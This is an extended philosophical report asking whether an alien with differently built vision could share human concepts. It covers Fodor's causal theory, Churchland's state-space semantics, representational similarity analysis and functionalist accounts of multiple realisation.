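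Fodor accepts that WATER and H₂O are different concepts with the same content, because he thinks a concept consists of a content together with a mode of presentation. Frege held that modes of presentation were abstract and belonged to the meaning, but Fodor takes them to be objects in the mind, more like words than meanings. Someone who hears only that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter knows the same thing about each, yet can still wonder whether they were the same man. Her two concepts seem to differ in little more than the names.

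This complicates the reference view, since the alien might share the content of our CAT without sharing the concept. However, blob pairs would not necessarily prevent it from sharing both. They help cause the alien's thought that a cat is there, but they need not be part of the mental word for cat in that thought.

Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, asks how anyone could tell whether two thinkers have the same mental word. Physical form cannot be the test, since nobody expects one brain's word for dog to have the same form as another's. Fodor also cannot appeal to function, meaning what the words cause and what causes them. He has long argued that no two people's concepts match in function, because function depends on everything else a person believes. Aydede concludes that concepts as Fodor describes them fail his own demand for publicity, the requirement that different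 people can share a concept. Glock, in his article *Concepts*, defends Frege's related charge that concepts cannot be shared if they are items in individual minds. Fodor answers Frege that many minds can contain examples of one type, just as all vertebrates have spines though each spine belongs to one animal. Aydede objects that Fodor has not explained what would make two mental words examples of one type.

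Fodor could give up the claim that concepts are public and say that only their contents are. Aydede objects that our generalisations about people's thoughts depend on more than content. People feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby, but not when they believe that Clark Kent is, though Clark Kent is Superman. If reference were all that people had in common, it would be hard to see how we could state the generalisation about Superman without committing ourselves to the same one about Clark Kent. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the view that reference is enough, but it applies to humans as well as to the alien. If Aydede is right, Fodor's theory leaves it unclear whether any two humans share the concept CAT, as opposed to its content.

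### Two kinds the alien cannot tell apart

The alien faces greater difficulties if it has only pooled pair counts. For example, two kinds of black moth that live on dark bark might have bright wing marks that look quite different to us, and we might call one kind carpenters and the other weavers. If the marks have the same pooled pair counts, both kinds put the alien in exactly the same state.

On the theory of asymmetric dependence, the alien's concept cannot mean *carpenter*. If carpenters stopped causing it, weavers would have to stop too, but the reverse is equally true, so the dependence is not asymmetric. For the same reason it cannot mean *weaver*. Nor can it mean *carpenter or weaver*, because the link with the combined category would break along with either of the others. The theory therefore gives the concept no content, which is hard to believe. The encyclopedia discusses a similar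 case, in which people could not tell jadeite from nephrite and called both minerals jade. They were presumably still thinking about something when they thought about jade. It is more natural to say that the alien has one concept that covers both moths. In that case it lacks our concepts *carpenter* and *weaver*, though we can easily form a concept with the same reference as its own.

The alien need not remain in this position. Fodor (2004) rejects the assumption, often made by psychologists, that having a concept involves being able to tell the things it applies to from everything else. His list of indirect routes explains how a creature could have a concept without this ability. No further processing of the pooled counts would separate the moths, but a difference in smell might, or an instrument that beeped only for weavers. The alien could also ask a human. If it used "weaver" for whatever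 she used it for, its thoughts would be connected to weavers through her eyesight. Many people depend on jewellers in this way to tell diamonds from imitations.

On this account, two aliens with identical vision could have different concepts because only one of them had a human friend. Although this sounds odd, most of us acquire concepts of particular diseases and subatomic particles from other people in the same way. The alien with the friend can think about weavers, but it still cannot tell by looking that a moth is one.

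### Whether primitives fix what a creature can observe

If the alien can acquire a concept through a friend, its primitives do not determine which concepts it can have. They might still determine its observational concepts, the ones it can apply directly to what it perceives. Fodor and the philosopher Paul Churchland discussed a similar idea in 1988 while debating whether our theories affect what we observe.

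Fodor had argued that early perception is largely unaffected by our beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. He inferred that people with different theories can still observe the same things. Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that this would only show that all humans have the same built-in assumptions. Their agreement would last "only until the first mutant or alien comes along". Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, recalled a book that divided worries into the Real and the Merely Baroque, and put Churchland's aliens in the second group. His reply was fair, since he was concerned with agreement among human scientists, but it leaves open what such an alien could observe.

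Churchland thought perception was less rigid than Fodor supposed, because people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within a week or so. Fodor answered that we should expect some flexibility in the connection between eye and hand, since a growing body has to keep readjusting it. He added that people adapt well only if they can actively handle things. Even on Churchland's reading, the experiment does not show that training can replace one set of primitives with another.

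Churchland also argues that the same sensations can lead to very different observations, depending on what a person has learned. This argument does not depend on changing early vision. A trained musician hears a particular chord where other people hear only a pleasant sound. With different training, a listener might recognise middle C as an oscillation of 262 cycles per second. Churchland imagines a community whose members grow up believing that heat is a fluid called caloric. When they touch a simmering kettle, they judge without reflection that its caloric is under high pressure. Their nerves are like ours, but their observational concept is different, and it refers to nothing because caloric does not exist.

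If this is right, creatures with the same primitives can have different observational concepts. Creatures with different primitives might also share some. Churchland holds that a person can observe a feature only if it exists and the person's senses respond to it reliably. An alien that keeps its pairs with their places could meet both conditions for most edges. A human could point out edges until the alien recognised them as readily as a musician recognises chords. No amount of this teaching would let the alien with pooled counts observe the difference between carpenters and weavers without some other help.

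Fodor would describe the successful lessons differently. He thought that perceptual systems produce judgements about how things appear, and that theories change how we describe our experiences without changing the experiences. In his view, Churchland had not shown that musicians hear differently because they know musical theory. They might only have learned new labels, or have listened to a lot of music. Similarly, the alien might have learned to apply the word "edge" to something that looked the same as before. We could test whether the lessons made it better at spotting faint edges in tasks where the word didn't help, and whether practice at looking without the lessons worked just as well.

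The two also disagree about what would give the alien's new word its meaning. Churchland argues that an observation term with no connection to other beliefs would be useless, because nothing would follow from applying it. He concludes that the network of beliefs around the term gives it at least part of its meaning. The alien's "edge" might then differ in meaning from ours if the alien believed different things about edges, even if it applied the word to all the same things. Fodor replies that the word might always come with a network of beliefs without getting its meaning from them. A sentence that calls something an edge is true if and only if the thing is an edge, whatever else the speaker believes.

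I think Fodor is right that Churchland's argument leaves a gap. A term from which nothing followed would be useless in reasoning, but it might still refer to something. But Fodor's reply assumes that the alien's word refers to edges, and his causal theory has not yet explained how it could refer to edges rather than to patterns of blob pairs. The disagreement matters less for the alien's concept CAT. On Churchland's account, a difference in meaning would come from different beliefs about cats, and an alien with blob-pair vision could share all our beliefs about cats.

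## The view that concepts are shared when internal states have the same structure

Churchland later developed his idea that meaning depends on a network of beliefs into a geometrical theory, state-space semantics. On this theory, a concept is a position or region in a space, and two concepts are similar in content to the extent that they occupy similar positions. The alien would share, or nearly share, our concept CAT if its CAT lay close to FOX and LYNX and far from CUSHION, as ours presumably does. This would be true whether the alien's perception started from edges or from blob pairs.

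### Positions in a space

If a brain had only three neurons, three numbers would describe its state at any moment, one for how strongly each neuron was firing. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each possible state a point in three-dimensional space, so we can calculate the distance between any two states. We can do the same for a brain with a billion neurons, using a billion coordinates.

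Churchland illustrated the theory with faces. As Fodor and Lepore describe it, each dimension of his space stands for a property that affects how similar faces look, such as the width of the nose. Faces that people find similar should therefore lie close together. He drew three dimensions for simplicity, but thought the real space probably had at least twenty. Fodor and Lepore see little new in this, because psychologists had long described concepts as bundles of features, and a dimension is just a feature that comes in degrees.

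The theory fits some well-known findings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention that different people judge similarity in much the same way, and that people identify a word faster when it immediately follows a related word. If related concepts lie close together, the brain's state presumably has a shorter distance to move from one to the other.

### Whose dimensions count

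In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions only within a single space. Suppose that my concept CAT has the value 0.8 on a dimension of furriness and yours has the same value on a dimension of size. The numbers match, but our concepts may have nothing in common. We would first have to establish that the dimensions mean the same thing in both minds, which they called "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again" (quoted in Laakso and Cottrell). A theory meant to require only similar contents would therefore still require identical contents for its dimensions.

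The alien case makes this objection more pressing. If the dimensions of our space are oriented edges and those of the alien's are blob pairs, the two spaces have no dimension in common. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland, like many cognitive scientists, believes "deep down" that only sensory properties can be dimensions. That view would settle which dimensions to use, but it would leave similarity undefined between our concept of a cat and the alien's, and between Helen Keller's concepts and those of people who can see.

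Dimensions such as furriness and animacy would be easier to share, but something has to give them their content. On Churchland's theory, placing CAT high on the dimension of furriness means that the inference from "it is a cat" to "it is furry" is part of the concept CAT. FURRY cannot then get its content from its connection with CAT, because that would be circular. Giving FURRY a position in another space only postpones the problem. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to accept that dimensions get their content from causal links with the world. They reply that if a causal link with furry things can give FURRY its content, a causal link with cats should be able to do the same for CAT. The space would then be unnecessary, and the theory would become the view that concepts are shared when they refer to the same things.

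People's dimensions also differ. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept NEBRASKA has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. Two people with the same dimensions may still weight them differently. One might think being well read is important in a philosopher but not in an engineer, while the other thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to decide how far such differences make the concepts themselves different.

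### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell accept that, in state-space semantics, the meaning of a state depends on its relations to other states. They deny that we have to match dimensions in order to compare these relations. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Present the same *m* stimuli to both systems, and record the state that each stimulus produces in each system.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the states for every pair of stimuli. If two states have the coordinates x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, the distance between them is √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …].
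3. List each system's m(m − 1)/2 distances in the same order.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

The comparison doesn't require pairing neurons in one system with neurons in the other, so the systems can have different numbers of neurons. Two tables of distances between the same towns can agree perfectly even if one is in miles and the other in kilometres, and we can check this without knowing any town's coordinates. Similarly, the correlation between the two lists of distances stays the same if we shift, rotate, reflect or uniformly enlarge all the points in one of the spaces. The correlation is 1 if the distances in one list are an exact increasing linear function of those in the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

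Edelman's theory of vision also relies on comparing relations. It builds on the psychologist Roger Shepard's observation that the brain's state for a square only has to be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for a taste. The state does not have to be square itself. Shepard called this a second-order isomorphism, because the match is between the relations among objects and the relations among the states that represent them. Edelman proposed that each of a small number of detectors responds most strongly to one familiar shape, and less strongly to other shapes the more they differ from it. The alien could build such detectors from blob pairs and we could build them from edges. If both sets of detectors preserved the similarities among the shapes themselves, the two creatures' states would have the same geometry. But this assumes a measure of similarity among shapes that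 does not depend on either creature. Edelman acknowledges that we could choose such a measure in more than one way, though he thinks the exact choice is not critical.

Neuroscientists use a procedure very similar to Laakso and Cottrell's, called representational similarity analysis. According to Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the table of distances captures which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. Researchers often compare only the order of the distances, so that they don't have to assume a linear relation between the two sets. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential study in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed pictures of animate and inanimate objects to humans and monkeys. They measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using brain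 scans for the humans and recordings from single cells for the monkeys. The tables of distances matched closely. In both species, the states for animate and inanimate things were further apart than, for example, the states for human faces and human bodies. The procedure allowed the researchers to compare the two species without matching regions of the human scans to single monkey neurons, which would have been impossible.

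### Four patterns in two codes

We now apply the procedure to the codes described earlier. Let A be the pattern 1100, B 0110, C 0011 and E 1110. The edge-like code records the differences between neighbouring places, which are 0, −1, 0 for A and +1, 0, −1 for B. These differ by 1 in all three positions, so the distance is √3, or about 1.73. The alien's code records which conjunction detectors fire. A activates only the detector for places 1 and 2, and B only the detector for places 2 and 3. Two detectors differ, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41.

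| Patterns compared | Neighbouring differences | Conjunction pairs with their places |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| B and C | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.41 |
| A and E | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| B and E | 1 | 1.41 |
| C and E | 1.41 | 2 |

Both codes distinguish all four patterns, since none of the distances is zero, but the two lists of distances have a correlation of about −0.19. In the edge-like code, A and C are the furthest apart because they have opposite edges at the same place. In the alien's code, they are no further apart than most other pairs. B is closest to E in the edge-like code, but equally close to A, C and E in the alien's code.

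Six distances are too few for the exact correlation to mean much, so a larger set is worth checking. Both codes give each of the eleven patterns of four places with at least two bright blobs a different state. These patterns give 55 distances, and the correlation is about 0.12. Edelman distinguishes several degrees of faithfulness in a representation. The weakest requires only that different things have different states, a stronger one also preserves each thing's nearest neighbour, and the strongest preserves the order of all the distances. By these standards, the alien's code matches the edge-like code only in the weakest sense.

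If sharing a state means having the same geometry, the alien's early visual states differ from ours even when they contain the same information. Its concepts may still match ours, because later processing can change the distances. Suppose both creatures learn that A and E mark edible berries and that B and C mark poisonous ones. At a later stage, each brain might have one state for all edible berries and another for all poisonous ones. In both creatures, the distances from A to E and from B to C would then be zero and the other four distances would be equal, so the correlation at this stage would be 1. A defender of the view therefore has to specify the stage at which geometry matters for having a concept.

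### Colour networks with different inputs

Laakso and Cottrell tested whether learning can bring about this kind of agreement. They trained artificial neural networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data came from an instrument that measures how much light a sample reflects at different wavelengths. They kept twelve readings for each sample and encoded them in different ways, which they compared to the senses of different "species":

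- The **real** encoding gave each of the twelve readings as a number between 0 and 1.
- The **binary** encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The **Gaussian** encoding spread each reading over five units, and the units closest to its value were the most active.
- The **sequential** encoding ignored the readings and gave only the sample's three-digit number in the list, with one unit for each digit.

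The last of these encodings is less arbitrary than it seems. The samples were numbered in order of colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows, so a sample's number was a clue to its colour. But the distances between encoded numbers did not always match how far apart the samples were in this order. Sample 345 was as close to sample 245 as 245 was to 244, because each pair differed by one in a single digit.

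For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting points. Each network had three hidden units between its inputs and its five outputs. The researchers measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network, and compared these distances across networks. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings when both were real, binary or Gaussian. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower. In diagrams of the hidden states, the colours formed groups that would make sense to a human, although greens were mixed with other colours in the real, binary and Gaussian inputs.

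A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a version of the sequential encoding and a version of the real encoding with all 61 original readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding but different numbers of hidden units was 0.934 for both encodings. Ten further networks with five hidden units each gave average correlations of 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one. Distances between hidden states had average correlations with distances between inputs of only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the hidden states were not just copies of the inputs.

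These results show that differences in the number of neurons need not produce differences in structure. They are weaker evidence about differences in the senses, because three of the four encodings were similar. The distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, although Laakso and Cottrell had expected the distances to differ. The edge-like code and the alien's code differ much more than these three encodings do. The sequential encoding makes a better comparison, because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. In the second experiment, the correlation between the hidden states of the sequential and real networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that they trained the networks for less time. They may be right, but networks that shared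 an encoding had closely matching hidden states after the same amount of training.

The networks were also trained on the same labels. As in the example of the berries, if every network moved all the reds to one point, all the yellows to another and so on, with the five points equally far apart, the correlation would be 1 whatever the inputs were. A high correlation may therefore mainly show that the networks had learned to sort the samples correctly. We would learn more by comparing only the distances among the reds, or only the distances between the centres of the five colour groups. Laakso and Cottrell acknowledged the assumption of shared labels, asking how far different species would agree in their internal states if they already agreed about the labels. For the alien, this means assuming that it already counts the same animals as cats. This report later discusses whether different minds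 would arrive at the same categories without shared labels, along with evidence from much larger networks.

### Whether matching brain states have matching contents

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied in 1999 that it answered a different question. They had asked how people with different semantic dimensions could have similar concepts, while Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare brains with different numbers of neurons. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position on it is how strongly the neuron is firing. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property such as animacy, and a position on it reflects how animate the thinker believes something is. Fodor and Lepore compare Laakso and Cottrell's question to asking how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, a good question that has nothing in particular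 to do with meaning. To get from brains to meanings, Churchland would need an argument that brain states in matching positions also have matching contents, and they think he has none.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that adding a dimension can change a concept. Suppose you and I both classify things as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light, and we put rocks in the same place on these dimensions. I have no other dimensions, but you also classify things by how animate they are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts ROCK match on every dimension we share, yet it seems wrong to call them similar. The same doubt applies to Homer's concept of water and ours. He presumably knew that water was wet, drinkable and liable to freeze, but our concept is part of a theory with many dimensions that his lacked. Fodor and Lepore think the problem affects brain states as well.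 A pattern of firing that makes an animal with a small brain flee might not have that effect if the same neurons were part of a larger brain.

The rock example is a good objection to Churchland's version of the reply, in which we look for the smaller space inside the larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, which uses every dimension of both spaces. If we compared our concepts of rocks, bricks, turtles and mice, your belief about animacy would move ROCK away from BRICK and towards the animals, so your distances would no longer match mine. But the result depends on which concepts we compare. If we compared only different kinds of rock, and you thought them all equally animate, animacy would add nothing to the distances, and the correlation could be perfect despite our disagreement. The procedure also has no threshold for how high the correlation must be for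 two people to share a concept, so the problem about Nebraska remains.

The objection that neural spaces are not semantic spaces is harder to answer. Laakso and Cottrell assume, as Churchland does, that the distances between brain states capture their content, and show that we can then compare contents across different brains. This answers the charge that such comparisons are impossible, but it gives no independent reason to believe the assumption. Anyone who thinks that content depends on causal links with the world will reject that assumption.

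The four patterns give one reason to doubt this view. In the edge-like code, A and C are the same distance from B and the same distance from E, so exchanging the states for A and C would leave all six distances unchanged. Someone who had only the table of distances, without the names of the patterns, could not tell which state was about A and which was about C. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this difficulty by labelling each state with the stimulus that produced it, but that relies on a causal link of the kind Fodor appeals to. A defender could reply that a real mind has thousands of concepts, and that their distances probably fit together in only one way. Even if so, a unique match between two minds would show only that their states correspond, and would not explain why any of the states is about cats.

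### High scores from different features

Even if the procedure finds that two systems have similar geometries, they may not work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that systems can have very similar geometries even though they respond to completely different features of the stimuli.

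In the simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues, two systems represent a set of objects, each with two measured features plotted as a point on a plane. One system treats objects as similar if their points are close together, and the other if their points lie in the same direction from the origin, at any distance. When the objects cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters differ in both position and direction, so the two systems' patterns of similarity are highly correlated. When they cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are far apart but in the same direction, so the correlation is low. They call the misleading agreement a mimic effect, and the correlation's dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

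The alien's code shows the modulation effect too. If we keep A and C but replace B and E with 1101 and 1011, the correlation between the edge-like code and the conjunction code rises from about −0.19 to about 0.82, even though neither code has changed. A researcher who chose the second set of patterns might conclude that the human and the alien had much the same early vision.

More realistic systems behave in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories, and others on copies of the photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These other networks came to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and close to chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them resembled the distances between the categories in the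 normal network. On photographs with the pixels, the resulting network's geometry matched the normal network's about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. The match was much weaker when the distances between the pixels were unrelated to the normal network's geometry.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using small patches instead of single pixels. Networks that relied on the patches matched the geometry of the recordings as well as networks trained on natural photographs did. In both experiments, however, the researchers deliberately copied a known geometry, and we would not expect such a match to happen by accident.

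The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues addresses this objection. They arranged the pixels according to a simple hierarchy of categories, rather than copying measurements from a brain. The pixels for animate things were close together, and within that group the pixels for faces were close to one another. With this arrangement, the match to the geometry of the human inferior temporal cortex was as good as that of a network trained on natural photographs. Real images have a similar hierarchy. Dogs and cats are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane, in shape, colour and texture alike. A system that used only texture could therefore have much the same geometry as one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues claim only that this could explain the published similarities between networks and brains.

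If a single pixel can produce the same geometry as the features in a natural photograph, a difference as modest as the one between edges and blob pairs need not prevent the alien from having internal states with the same structure as ours. But this finding also makes sameness of structure look too easy to achieve. A network that identified dogs by a pixel in the corner would seem to share our concept DOG when tested on the altered photographs, though it is more natural to say that it has only learned to detect the pixel. Some researchers might reply that sharing a representation just means having the same geometry. But as Dujmović and colleagues point out, the geometry depends on the images used in the test. The pixel network's geometry was close to the normal network's on one set of photographs and far from it on the other, so it is unclear which set should decide what they share.

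Dujmović and colleagues recommend that researchers test systems on more varied stimuli, run experiments that separate features that usually occur together, and combine several methods. For the alien, we might use some photographs of cats with the outline intact but the coat's mottling altered, and others with the mottling intact but the outline altered. If the two creatures' distances matched on all of these, the agreement would be much harder to attribute to features that merely happen to occur together.

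### Choosing a measure and choosing the stimuli

Correlating distances is only one of many ways to compare two systems. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams reports that a recent review found well over thirty methods in use. Some are nearly the same, but others measure different things. A geometric measure tests whether two systems arrange their states in the same way, so it gives the same result whichever system we start with. A predictive measure tests how well we can predict one system's states from the other's, and the result may depend on which system we predict from. For example, we could in principle predict an alien's pooled pair counts from a human's record of the same image, but not the reverse.

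The measures often disagree. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) attributes this to similarity having several dimensions, and combines measures instead of looking for a single best one. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) notes that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a widely used measure can indicate similarity where there is none when there are few samples relative to the number of features.

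A measure that ignores more of the differences between systems can miss ones that matter. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe an earlier family of measures that ignored any difference that a reversible linear transformation could remove. Critics found that these measures made trained networks look like untrained ones. Such a measure would also count two codes as the same if a single linear step could convert either into the other, even if the codes differed greatly in which images they placed close together. State-space semantics could not use it, because the theory identifies content with the distances between images in a code.

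Khaous and Wisniewski think researchers have given too much attention to the choice of measure and too little to the choice of stimuli. They studied 27 ways of representing speech, including trained networks and simple descriptions of the sound, in fifteen languages. Vowels, unlike most stimuli, have an independent standard for comparison. Researchers can measure each vowel's two main resonances directly from the recording and use them to place the vowel on a plane. Khaous and Wisniewski could therefore check how well the distances in each representation matched the distances between vowels on that plane. This is close to Shepard's second-order isomorphism, with sounds instead of shapes.

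Networks trained on speech and other audio typically scored about 0.90, compared with about 0.85 for simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies. Untrained networks scored about 0.50, and a network trained only on images scored about 0.33. These figures suggest caution about Laakso and Cottrell's correlations, because we can't tell how impressive a correlation of 0.8 is without knowing what networks would score before they had learned anything about colour.

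The advantage of the trained networks over the simple descriptions was 0.0545. Replacing some vowels with the same number of others changed this advantage by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Increasing the number of vowels from five to twenty-eight changed it by only 0.005. The ranking of the models held up when these choices varied, but the ranking of the languages did not.

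If the same is true of animals, showing the human and the alien more pictures would not be enough to settle whether they share the structure of CAT. The correlation might be high for a set of cats, foxes and cushions, and low for a set of cats, lynxes and stuffed cats. Someone who holds that sharing a concept means sharing a structure would need a reason beyond the distances themselves to prefer one set to the other.

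## The view that states are shared when they play the same role

A table of distances shows which of a creature's states are alike, but not what those states do. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the state it is, just as anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue. On this view, the alien is seeing a cat if it is in a state that cats in plain view normally cause, and if that state, together with its other states, leads it to believe that a cat is there, expect purring and put the fish away. Whether the alien's perception is built from edges or blob pairs doesn't matter in itself.

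A physical state realises a role if it plays that role, and a mental state is multiply realisable if different kinds of physical state could play its role. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam used this idea against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If that theory is true, mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be in the same physical-chemical state when they feel it. Since the theory covers every mental state, a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that we could find one, such as hunger, if mammals and octopuses share it but its physical basis differs between them.

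In Putnam's version of functionalism, a table describes the whole creature. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, it gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. A very small table might look like this:

| Current state | No cat in view | Cat in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the fish out and stays in state 1 | Covers the fish and goes to state 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the fish covered, then stays in state 2 (probability 0.9) or returns to state 1 (0.1) | Keeps the fish covered and stays in state 2 |

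State 2 resembles the belief that a cat is nearby. Seeing a cat causes it, it usually continues after the cat is out of sight, and it leads whoever is in it to keep the fish covered. The table doesn't mention neurons, edges or blobs, so both the human and the alien could fit it.

But the human and the alien each fit other tables too. A longer table could include a state for every early detector, and the human's would then have entries for edges where the alien's had entries for pairs. Putnam accepts that one system can fit many tables, and says it has a functional organisation only relative to a description. So we can't use functionalism to decide whether the two creatures share a state until we have chosen a grain, which is how finely we describe the roles.

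### Marr's three levels

Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation suggests where to look for a suitable grain. *The Philosophy and the Approach* illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits our rules for paying: buying nothing costs nothing, the total is the same whatever order the goods come in and however they are divided into piles, and returning an item refunds its price. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to add them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as it may when a child adds with a pencil.

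The human and the alien seem to match at the top level and differ at the middle one. Both have to work out from an image what is on the step, but the human represents the image by edges and the alien by pairs of blobs. Similarly, two cash registers can print the same bills although one works in decimal and the other in binary. Most examples in the debate about multiple realisation concern differences in material. The difference here doesn't depend on material, since an alien made of silicon could detect edges and a creature with neurons like ours could start from blob pairs.

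*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) restates the levels as two mappings. One assigns each physical state to an algorithmic state, and the other, h, assigns each algorithmic state to a state at the top level. Either mapping can assign many states to the same state. If a is the human's algorithmic state on seeing the cat and b is the alien's, then a and b can differ even though h(a) = h(b). On this account, multiple realisability follows from describing a system at a coarser grain, so it needs no separate evidence. Critics of multiple realisation think this account makes it too easy to achieve.

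### Behaviour, recognition and early processing

The two creatures' states play the same role in everyday behaviour, such as putting the fish away. Whether they also do so in early processing depends on which alien we mean. Difference pairs play nearly the same role as edge detectors, but conjunction pairs have no counterpart among the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described.

Object recognition lies between these, and the early difference might show up there in mistakes and delays. Marr held that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack important information. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Both implemented the same computational theory, but evidence from human perception counted against the first and supported the second. Similar experiments could distinguish the alien's vision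 from ours.

The pattern of confusions would be one clue. When a pattern is flashed very briefly, a creature may mostly confuse states that are close together. If so, the distances calculated earlier for 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1110 suggest that a creature with the edge-like code would mistake 0110 for 1110 most often, while an alien with conjunction pairs would mistake it for each of the other three about equally often.

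Reaction times would be another clue. Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether the objects differed only by a rotation or also by a mirror reflection. Response times increased linearly with the angle of rotation, as if people were turning one object in their minds until it matched the other. A half-turn of a flat figure doesn't change its pooled pair counts, so an alien with only those counts should match an upside-down figure as fast as an upright one, whereas a human who turns the figure mentally should be slowest when it is upside down.

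Illusions are harder to interpret, because they have different sources. A line drawing of a transparent cube seems to flip between two positions in depth, partly because it fits two solid shapes equally well. An alien that recovers depth from drawings might therefore see the flip too. The afterimage of a light bulb depends mainly on the physical mechanisms of vision, which the alien might share. The tilt aftereffect is a more useful test. After a person stares at lines leaning slightly left, upright lines seem to lean to the right. The usual explanation is that cells tuned to the left-leaning lines have become less responsive. An alien without cells tuned to orientation might not experience this, unless similar cells existed at a later stage of its visual processing.

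All these effects appear in behaviour, so even to claim that two creatures behave alike, we have to say how finely we are comparing their behaviour. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that the role of many mental states depends on how fast a creature responds. If the human recognises an angry cat in a third of a second and the alien takes three seconds, only the human will move its hand in time.

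### The case for a coarse grain

Some true generalisations can be stated only in a coarse description. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives the example of Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of shell beads, passing banknotes or signing cheques. A physical description of all these exchanges would be a long list of unlike events, and what they had in common physically would not be what interests an economist. Fodor thought psychology was probably similar, since a nervous system may achieve one psychological end by many neurological means.

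The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that fits the alien better. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would link one way of seeing a crash to one series of finger movements, and would miss the general pattern. An alien living there would dial the second 1 too, because it had seen a crash, wanted help and knew the number. If we used the fact that its vision starts from blob pairs to deny that it had seen a crash, we would need two explanations where one seems to be enough.

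Putnam adds that similar behaviour gives us some reason to expect similar functional organisation, but much less reason to expect similar physical details. However, a very coarse description of the organisation fits too many things. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them "liberalism". If seeing a cat required only a state that cats cause and that leads to suitable movements, an automatic cat flap might count as seeing cats. A very fine description fits too few things, because no two humans would both fit it.

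### Whether leaving out detail is enough

Polger and Shapiro (2023) object in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that a description can leave out details without the thing it describes having several realisations. Water is still H₂O when we call it "the stuff that fills the oceans". Likewise, "sees a cat" may be true of both creatures even if there is no single kind of state that both are in.

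They also think Fodor chose a bad example. Gresham's law originally concerned coins that people had worn down or shaved, leaving the metal worth less than the face value. People spent these coins and saved the good ones. The law therefore depends on what money is made of and how it wears. This is a fair reply about coins, but it is weaker against Pylyshyn's example, because it is hard to see how the details of the pedestrian's neurons would improve the prediction.

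The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a more serious objection in 1999. As Cao summarises it, supporters of multiple realisation describe minds in broad terms but brains in detail. If we described both at the same level of detail, humans and octopuses would be similar in both pain and brains under a broad description, and different in both under a detailed one. The objection also applies to the alien. Broadly, both creatures have detectors that respond to small parts of an image and pass their output to stages that recognise animals. Their detectors differ in detail, but their confusions and reaction times probably do too. A convincing case of multiple realisation would be an alien that had the same confusions and reaction times as us but still started from blob pairs.

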